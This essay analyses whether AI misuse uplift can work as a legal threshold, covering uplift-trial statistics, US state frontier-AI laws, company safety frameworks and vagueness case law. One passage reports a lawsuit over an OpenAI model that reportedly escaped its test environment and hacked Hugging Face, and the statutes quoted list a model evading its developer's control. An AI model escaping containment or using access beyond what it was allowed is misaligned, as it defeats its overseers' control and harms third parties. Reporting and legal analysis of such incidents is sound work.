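# Misuse Uplift from AI as a Legal Threshold: Whether Courts and Regulators Can Apply It

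## What misuse uplift is and who has to decide it

Misuse uplift is how much more able a person is to cause a given harm with an AI model than without it. The harms at issue are mostly biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and the models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers publish frontier frameworks, which are policies stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws to oversee the most capable models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Laws and company policies increasingly attach duties to "meaningful", "significant" or "material" help for someone who wants to do harm, so someone will eventually have to decide whether a particular model gives that help.

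Showing misuse uplift takes a comparison, because dangerous-sounding output proves little by itself. A chatbot may explain how a toxin acts on the body, but a library book may explain it too. Much safety testing has nonetheless examined only the output. In red-teaming, for instance, a developer asks specialists to coax harmful answers out of a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises end once the harmful content appears. The testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

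### Two success rates

Take an invented example. Researchers recruit 200 people without laboratory training and set all of them the same safe exercise, which resembles a step in something dangerous. They draw lots. Half of the people may search the web; the other half may search the web and also use a language model. In the first group 4 of 100 succeed, in the second 8 of 100. There are two usual ways to express the gain:

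- risk ratio = 8% ÷ 4% = 2
- risk difference = 8% − 4% = 4 percentage points

Both figures are correct, but they will sound quite different to a jury. A lawyer suing the developer will say that the model doubles an attacker's chances, and the developer's lawyer will answer that it changed the outcome for about 4 people in 100.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. But if nobody succeeds without the model, the calculation divides by zero. They treat the resulting infinity as a sign that the model has made a previously incapable person capable, and they want such cases to get the highest scrutiny. That is sensible if the true success rate without the model is zero. In a small trial, however, a single success with the model and none without it would also give an infinite ratio, and that success may be luck.

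The word "uplift" has no settled use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists conflicting definitions. The research institute RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) has applied it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it meant the improvement of one model version over another. Two companies could therefore both promise a regulator to measure uplift, and both do so, but report figures that can't be compared.

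### Five choices behind the number

The comparison has no answer until someone specifies the actor, the baseline, the task, the size of gain that counts, and the certainty required.

Suppose expert teams did the exercise instead of novices, and their success rate rose from 60 to 64 in 100. The risk difference would still be 4 points, but the risk ratio would drop to about 1.07. So the outcome of a case can depend on which actor is chosen. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a Frontier Model Forum brief on its member companies' policies, reports full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. Several developers also watch for help to people with doctorates. Researchers also can't recruit actual terrorists. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial, the design in the invented example), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed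 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. They found that researchers instead use students, professionals or other stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use. If the comparison group in the example could use an older, free language model as well as the web, perhaps 7 of them would succeed rather than 4. The risk ratio would then be 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.14, and the new model would hardly seem to matter. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies restrict the comparison group to web search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or other software. A developer who compares each new model with whatever is available that year may find little gain every time, even as the absolute danger rises. Comparing with the resources of a fixed past year avoids this problem, but the comparison becomes less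 realistic over time. The Frontier Model Forum calls the right baseline an open question.

Researchers can study only some of what an attacker might do, and they study it through a proxy task, a safe exercise that stands in for the dangerous one. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. A proxy task can also overstate the danger, because someone may do much better on a written exercise and still have no laboratory or materials. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough to produce a weapon.

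How large the gain must be is also unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning and that developers have to use their own judgment. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. The doubling in the invented example is smaller than that, but a regulator worried about mass casualties might well consider it enough.

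Certainty is the easiest of the five to overlook. Even if the language model made no difference, chance alone would split the example's 12 successes between the two groups at least as unevenly as 4 and 8 about 37% of the time. Specialists disagree about how much doubt of this kind is tolerable. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm, so they would accept a result that chance alone would produce up to 1 time in 20, provided that the trial is large enough to catch real effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a limit of 1 in 200 for new causal claims, given that published findings often fail to replicate. The invented trial fails both tests, but many real results could pass one and fail the other.

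Researchers have run trials on biological tasks, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studies cyber tasks. Such a trial estimates the effect of one model on one group of people doing one task at one point in time. Whoever applies a legal threshold will usually want to know something broader.

### Who decides, and when

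People have to judge misuse uplift before a developer releases a model, when a public authority enforces a rule against the developer, and after someone has done harm.

The developer decides first, before release, sometimes with an outside auditor, and a regulator may check the result. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. A verifier in that position inherits the developer's choice of actor, baseline and task unless the rule has already fixed them. The developer also has to forecast how well users will be able to exploit the model after a few more years of practice, which is harder than judging how well they can exploit it today.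 An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse the two.

Enforcement involves an attorney general or an agency, and then a court. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that this failure to keep its own commitment may have broken state law.

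On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The reported claims don't depend on uplift, since no human attacker was using the models. But the suit suggests what an uplift case would be like, because the state has to prove its allegations with evidence that the company largely holds. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says it still does not know the full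 extent of the problem because the company has not answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

After harm occurs, a judge or jury has to decide about one person's case. Victims' families and survivors of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI in federal court. The company has argued that chatbots "aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information" (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*), and in late November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If such a case reaches a jury, the jurors will probably want to know what the attacker could have found out without the chatbot. That is a question about one person's uplift, whereas uplift trials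 compare groups. In the invented example, about 4 of the 8 people who succeeded with the model would have succeeded without it, but the figures don't show which ones.

### How sure the decision-maker must be

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. American law has three main standards for finding facts, and a separate approach for courts that review a government agency:

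- Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard: the claim is more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence, for civil cases with more than money at stake, such as involuntary commitment: the claim is highly probable.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt, for crimes: the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt of guilt.
- Review of an agency's decision: the judge usually asks whether the agency had adequate evidence and gave a rational explanation, and does not decide the matter afresh.

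A criminal case can therefore fail while a civil suit over the same events goes forward. Prosecutors in North Carolina dropped an attempted-murder charge against James Gates's wife in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. Gates has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT helped her plan to kill him, as the Hindustan Times reported in *From murders to suicides*. He would ordinarily need to show only that his claims are more likely true than not, but the defendant is different, and he would also have to prove the chatbot's contribution.

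In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court also doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. The justices reasoned that this standard suits "specific, knowable facts", whereas a psychiatrist's conclusion depends on interpretation. A claim that an unreleased model will help attackers looks more like the psychiatrist's forecast than a finding about who fired a gun. The analogy is loose, since researchers can run experiments on a model, but it suggests that criminal liability for uplift would be very hard to establish before any harm has occurred.

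### Why a company's word may not serve a court

A vague word like "significant" does little harm inside a company, because the people who run the tests and the people who interpret the results work for the same employer, can ask each other what they meant, and can revise the policy the next year. Being too cautious also has modest consequences. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using its shared biosafety threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards, so a developer who cannot rule out uplift can act as if it were present.

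A plaintiff cannot win by showing that uplift can't be ruled out. The plaintiff must show that it is more likely than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Each side also has reason to choose the actor, baseline and measure that suit its case. One expert witness can truthfully testify to a doubling and another to a gain of 1 point over a free older model. The judge then has to give reasons that an appeal court can check, or tell a jury what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh many kinds of evidence together, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Engineers can work with that advice, but it would make a poor jury instruction because it sets no threshold.

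Courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" because jurors have seen careful and careless drivers, and judges have generations of decided cases to draw on. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of how much a language model helps a novice with a dangerous biological task. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit thresholds, such as a ratio above which review becomes mandatory. That would settle the size of gain but leave the other four choices open. Paskov and colleagues also warn that no single uplift study can give a definitive assessment of a system's safety.

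To make misuse uplift work as a legal threshold, drafters would therefore have to meet two requirements that may conflict. They would have to define the actor, baseline, task, size of gain and level of certainty precisely enough that a developer can tell in advance whether it meets the threshold. They would also have to ensure that a regulator, auditor or court can decide whether the threshold has been met from the evidence researchers can produce.

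## How laws and company policies word the threshold

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required AI developers to report to the US government on models with certain dangerous abilities. One was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording specifies whose ability counts and which tasks matter, but not what non-experts could already do or how much lowering is substantial. Nobody had to settle either point, because in practice the duty to report depended on the computing power used in training, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

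SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A court might then have had to decide, before anyone had been harmed, whether a model's help would be material.

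Its successor, SB 53, contains no such ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the approach "very light-touch". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standard for doing so. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk".

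### The definition three states share

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 later that year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

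All three define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words. In the California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model "will materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

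- gives "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Only the weapons item clearly concerns misuse uplift. A hacker who directs a model step by step seems to fall outside the cyber item, because a human is overseeing the conduct.

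The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" does not specify a probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Under this wording, someone could call the risk immaterial because the probability is low, or material because multiplying the two figures gives one expected death per year.

The phrase "materially contribute" implies a test of uplift, because a model's contribution is hard to call material if an attacker could have done the same thing just as easily without it. But the legislatures didn't say how large the contribution must be or specify the attacker. They also tied the contribution to the developer's conduct as a whole, including how it stores the model. A developer could therefore create a catastrophic risk with a model it has never released, for instance by leaving the model's weights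 (the numerical parameters that make it work) where a thief could copy them.

"Expert-level assistance," which looks like the most precise of the three phrases, describes the quality of the help rather than how much the recipient gains from it. An experienced virologist may get expert-level advice and learn nothing new, which fits the phrase but involves no uplift. Advice no better than a competent graduate student's may make a novice far more dangerous, but that uplift may not fit the phrase. It is also unclear which experts the legislatures had in mind. A developer could test for expert-level assistance by having specialists grade the model's answers, which costs much less than a trial with a comparison group, but the grades would not show whether the model materially contributes to anything.

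The casualty figure is easier to apply, but people still misread it. The California committee's analysis summarizes it as "more than 50 deaths", but the statute also counts serious injuries. An attack that kills 5 people and seriously injures 46 would meet the casualty figure. Ten unconnected attacks with ten victims each would not, because the harm must come from a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold.

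The definition has three exclusions. The important one for uplift excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is the closest the statutes come to a baseline for uplift. The other two cover lawful federal government activity and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

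### Fifty people or a hundred in New York

Lawyers' summaries of the New York law give two different casualty figures because they describe different versions of it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives 100 or more people, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives more than fifty. Governor Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025, and its text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), says "one hundred or more people". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed that article and replaced it. The replacement, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, says "more than fifty people" and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

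The amendment changed the casualty figure and, more importantly, the kind of duty placed on developers. The first version was close to SB 1047. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning harm that the developer's activities "caused or materially enabled". If a human attacker intervened, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The final version has neither the prohibition nor the rule about attackers, and its transparency provisions require summaries of assessments instead of a replicable record.

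### Europe's "significantly"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose models. It defines this as risk with a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not specify a number of casualties. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to be covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

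The wording closest to uplift is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. This risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. The second condition matters for skilled teams that could already carry out an attack, because a model might help them hurt more people even if it lowered no barriers for them.

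"Malicious actors" describes a motive and could mean anyone from a teenager to a government. The Code leaves each developer to define measurable risk tiers and justify the risks it accepts, so European regulators will depend on company thresholds much as the American states do.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers weapons that are not new. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold specifies the actor and the task, but it doesn't include a baseline or quantify "significantly".

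CB-2, for novel weapons, has a different structure. The model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier. In other words, a well-resourced team could use it to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. Footnotes explain most of the terms:

- The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs.
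- "Otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The specialists are few, perhaps hundreds.
- The weapon could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

Most of these are only examples ("e.g."), so a lawyer could still argue over whether a team with less money counts, but no legislature has been this specific.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with a basic relevant technical background, enabling them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could do without the model, which the framework defines as having unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop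 a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. An uplift trial could not test the second of these conditions, because it involves no human whose ability could improve.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses expected harm instead. A model reaches the first level for these weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000, it would add 10 expected deaths per year, even though the attacker would still almost certainly fail. To apply this wording, a developer would need to estimate how many people are trying to carry out such attacks, which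 no uplift trial can measure.

### A model that helps "significantly" and stays below the threshold

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it does not cross CB-2. It concedes that this is "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

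Under the wording of CB-2, a model can help a team significantly without meeting the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-funded team has a 2% chance of success on its own, 6% with the model and 40% with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chance of success (a risk ratio of 3), which most people would call significant. But it adds only 4 percentage points, about a tenth of the 38 that the specialist would add, so it clearly doesn't substitute for the specialist. CB-2 depends on whether the team reaches a particular level of capability, while a threshold based on uplift measures how much the team has improved.

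The case is more awkward because Anthropic had revised the CB-2 wording on 26 May, two weeks before the card, saying it wanted to better track "the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, the older wording focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Under a test of assistance, the sentence about significant uplift would be close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, though it doesn't specify that the uplift is toward novel weapons. An opposing lawyer would still compare the two wordings, and Anthropic would find it hard to defend calling the change a clarification if the outcome depended on it.

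A finding that the model falls short of CB-2 also would not settle whether it crosses the state-law threshold. A model can fall short of the world's few hundred best specialists and still give "expert-level assistance". But the statutes define catastrophic risk by what the developer does with the model, so effective safeguards on Fable 5 would count in Anthropic's favor. The same facts could therefore put a model below the company's threshold and above the statutory one, or the reverse.

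### How a company's own adjectives become enforceable

All three state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier framework, but none prohibits a model for giving too much help. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. If a company writes that it will install a safeguard before releasing a model that can "significantly help" novices, the state can penalize it for breaking that promise, and a court may have to decide what "significantly" means.

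How hard that would be depends on which part of the promise the company broke. The state needs only the company's own documents if the company skipped a test it had promised to run, or if it judged that a model had reached the threshold and released it without the safeguard. The case is harder if the company ran its tests and wrongly concluded that the model was below the threshold. The attorney general would then have to prove the uplift, using the company's definition and mostly the company's evidence.

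The attorney general could also allege a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. But the laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that reported an honest judgment on a close call, as Anthropic appears to have done in June, would probably not be liable for the statement. The exemption doesn't apply to the duty to comply with the framework.

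The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Legislature set $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version signed in December 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted) sets the same amounts as New York. Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so victims can't claim damages under the statutes. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

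This arrangement rewards vague drafting, because the attorney general can check a commitment to a fivefold risk ratio, while a developer who writes "significant" can argue over what it means. A developer can also change a threshold if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a court would first need to establish which version applied on the day in question. It might also need to establish which document applied, because Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain meaning, and addresses the specific terms of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A state may therefore be unable to enforce the wording of Anthropic's best-known policy.

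Illinois has gone furthest toward an outside check. From 1 January 2028, when the state's framework duty also begins, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and bars any payment that depends on the result. But the auditor examines compliance, including with the company's own framework, and a company can fully comply with a framework that sets a lenient threshold.

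California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, such as the computing threshold. The department must also consider whether parties other than the developer can verify these definitions. The instruction does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, which is much harder for outsiders to verify. New York's new oversight office can issue regulations and might eventually supply some of the missing detail.

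The table compares the wordings on the five choices behind any uplift figure. The row for the states covers only the weapons item, and the company rows use the versions discussed above. Several texts mention risk, but none specifies how certain a decision-maker must be that a model has reached the threshold.

| Text | Actor | Baseline | Task | Size of gain | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Non-experts | Not fixed | Design, synthesis, acquisition or use of a weapon | "Substantially" | Not fixed |
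| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not fixed | Partly: excludes public information | Creation or use of a weapon, with mass casualties | "Materially enable" | "Unreasonable risk", no probability |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Not fixed | Partly: excludes public information | Creation or release of a weapon; more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Materially contribute"; help must be "expert-level" | "Foreseeable and material risk", no probability |
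| EU Code of Practice | "Malicious actors" | Not fixed | Design through use of a weapon | "Significantly" | Left to the developer |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not fixed | Making or obtaining a known type of weapon, and using it | "Significantly help" | Not fixed |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023, as an example | Novel weapon, from design to deployment | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Not fixed |
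| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known threat | "Meaningful" | Not fixed |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Not fixed | Novel threat, or full production cycle | "Enable" | Not fixed |
| Google DeepMind, first level | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Not fixed | Attack scenarios with severe harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Not fixed |

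## Whether the wording gives fair notice

A developer facing a penalty under one of these laws could argue that the threshold is too vague to enforce. The US Constitution bars governments from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and judges have long refused to enforce laws that leave people guessing about what they prohibit. Lawyers call such laws void for vagueness. A court that accepts this defense may strike down the provision for everyone.

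The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard account of the rule against vague laws in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). A law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It must also give police, judges and juries standards explicit enough to keep them from making policy case by case. The Court also warned that vague laws can deter lawful speech, because people who can't tell where a boundary lies tend to stay further from it than they need to.

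Richard Grayned joined about 200 people demonstrating beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, in 1969. The city fined him $25 under an ordinance against willfully making a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The ordinance did not specify how much disturbance was too much. The justices called the question close, but remarked that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". They read the ordinance to cover only actual or imminent disruption, and upheld it because a court could measure a disturbance by its effect on normal school activities.

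Uplift thresholds also don't specify how much uplift is required. But witnesses could tell the Rockford court whether students had left their lessons to watch the protest, while nobody can observe anything comparable about a language model before an attack.

### What makes the test looser or stricter

Judges tolerate more vagueness in some kinds of law than in others. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982) concerned an Illinois village that required shops to buy a $150 license before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, which sold records, jewelry and smoking accessories, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against anyone. The Court upheld the ordinance even though testimony from the village's own attorney, president and police chief revealed confusion about which items it covered.

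They gave several reasons for leniency. Businesses can be expected to read the relevant law before they act, and can often ask officials what it means. The village had a procedure for requesting an interpretation, which nobody had used. Imprecise wording is also less serious when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. Requiring that the defendant acted knowingly reduces the problem further, because a shopkeeper can hardly market a pipe for drug use without intending that use. But judges should demand more clarity if a law threatens free speech or another constitutional right, and this is perhaps the most important factor.

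The state laws on frontier models start from a fairly strong position by these criteria. They regulate only a few very large companies and impose only civil penalties. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the heaviest duties begin to apply. But a developer's duty to follow its own framework has no knowledge requirement to narrow it, so a developer can violate it in good faith. The laws also require companies to publish statements about risk, so a developer could argue that the laws burden speech.

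Labeling a penalty civil may also protect a statute from a vagueness challenge less than it seems to. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018), the government was trying to deport a lawful permanent resident, James Dimaya, after two burglary convictions. Deportation is a civil matter, but four justices applied the strict test because the consequences are so grave. Justice Gorsuch, whose vote made a majority, saw no good reason to single out deportation when many civil laws impose similarly severe sanctions, and he doubted that due process often requires less than fair notice in civil cases. A developer would quote Gorsuch, and the state would answer that a $1 million fine is far less severe than deportation.

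### The crime a judge has to imagine

A developer's strongest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon. Federal law set a 15-year minimum sentence if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony", a term that included any felony involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors counted his conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun as one of the three.

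Earlier decisions required a judge to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether that case was risky enough, without considering what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. The justices had already disagreed about the ordinary case of attempted burglary. In 2007 a majority pictured an armed burglar meeting a guard or being chased by a homeowner, while Justice Scalia, dissenting, pictured an occupant shouting from a window and the burglar running away. The statute gave no reliable way to choose between the two.

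Writing for the majority in *Johnson*, Scalia found it unclear both how to estimate the risk a crime posed and how much risk was enough. Together these uncertainties made the law unconstitutional, though either might have been tolerable alone. In *Dimaya*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the federal criminal code's definition of a "crime of violence", which depended on whether an offense "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of force.

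The government warned in *Johnson* that dozens of other laws used phrases such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". Scalia replied that almost all of those laws apply to what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion, and that he did not generally doubt that such laws were constitutional. He quoted Justice Holmes in *Nash v. United States* (1913), an antitrust case, on how often "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

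### A real model and an imagined attacker

A forecast of uplift has features of both kinds of case, because the model and the developer's tests and safeguards are real but the attacker is usually hypothetical.

The same model can look dangerous if a judge pictures a novice using it and almost harmless if the judge pictures a trained biologist. The shared state definition doesn't specify which user to picture, just as the violent-felony statute didn't specify which burglar, and it doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as material. It therefore has both of the uncertainties that Scalia identified.

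Evidence about real attackers won't easily resolve this, because so few people have attempted a biological attack. Scalia was skeptical of statistics even for ordinary crimes. In one earlier case, the justices had relied on a government report about offenders who fail to show up for prison. He pointed out that no such report exists for most crimes, and that the available studies may use flawed methods or cover unusual cases. An uplift trial is better evidence in one respect, since researchers can design it around the disputed model, but they still have to choose the participants.

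The *Johnson* majority asked whether the danger of owning a shotgun included the chance that the owner would later use it in a crime, and if so, how remote a risk could be and still count. Justice Thomas thought the risk from possession was too remote because someone would have to take a further voluntary step before anyone got hurt. Every case of misuse uplift includes such a step. But Thomas was interpreting the statute, which he considered workable, so his reasoning would help a developer more in arguing that a risk is not "material" than in arguing that the word is void for vagueness.

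The state's best answer is that a judge in an uplift case could consider the facts, while the judges in *Johnson* had to ignore them. The court could hear what the model did in testing, who could access it, and which safeguards the developer had installed. It is also not unusual for the law to judge a risk to people nobody can identify. A jury can convict a driver of reckless endangerment for racing past a school even if no child was in the road.

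I expect most judges would accept that answer for a civil penalty, but the wording is still weak because it doesn't specify the attacker. Scalia's opinion distinguished disagreement over close cases, which even clear laws produce, from disagreement about the nature of the inquiry. If one judge compares novices and another compares expert teams, they are conducting different inquiries. Naming the actor and the baseline would solve much of this problem, even if the legislature never set a figure for the gain. The ordinance in *Grayned* set no figure for noise, but it was clear where to look for the disruption.

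The objection is also stronger against a prohibition than against a duty to follow a published framework. SB 1047 would have made developers predict what a court would call an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, developers write their own thresholds, so they can hardly claim that they had no notice of them. They could still complain that the attorney general was enforcing "significantly help" against one company while ignoring similar conduct by another.

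A state can't save a vague law simply by pointing to a case that it clearly covers. *Flipside* had required challengers to show that a law was vague in all its applications, unless it affected protected rights. *Johnson* rejected the idea that one obvious violation is enough to save a law. It cited a 1921 decision that struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable. So even if some future model plainly enabled novices to make a weapon, that alone would not defeat a vagueness challenge.

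If the state won an early vagueness challenge, the ruling might not last. The Supreme Court rejected vagueness arguments against the violent-felony clause in 2007 and 2011, then overruled both decisions in 2015 after nine years of trying to find a workable meaning.

### "Expert advice" and "expert-level assistance"

The Supreme Court has considered a phrase very close to the one in the state laws. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support", which includes "expert advice or assistance", to a designated foreign terrorist organization. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a human rights group and others wanted to train members of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, to resolve disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. They argued that the law's terms were too vague for them to know whether the training was legal.

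All nine justices rejected the vagueness argument, though three dissented on free speech. Congress had defined expert advice or assistance as advice or assistance "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge", and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a person of ordinary intelligence would understand that the plaintiffs' plan to teach international law fit that definition. He explained that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague because its application to others is unclear. Roberts contrasted the wording with terms such as "annoying", which depend on the listener's taste. He added that the law reduced any remaining vagueness by requiring supporters to know about the organization's designation or its terrorism.

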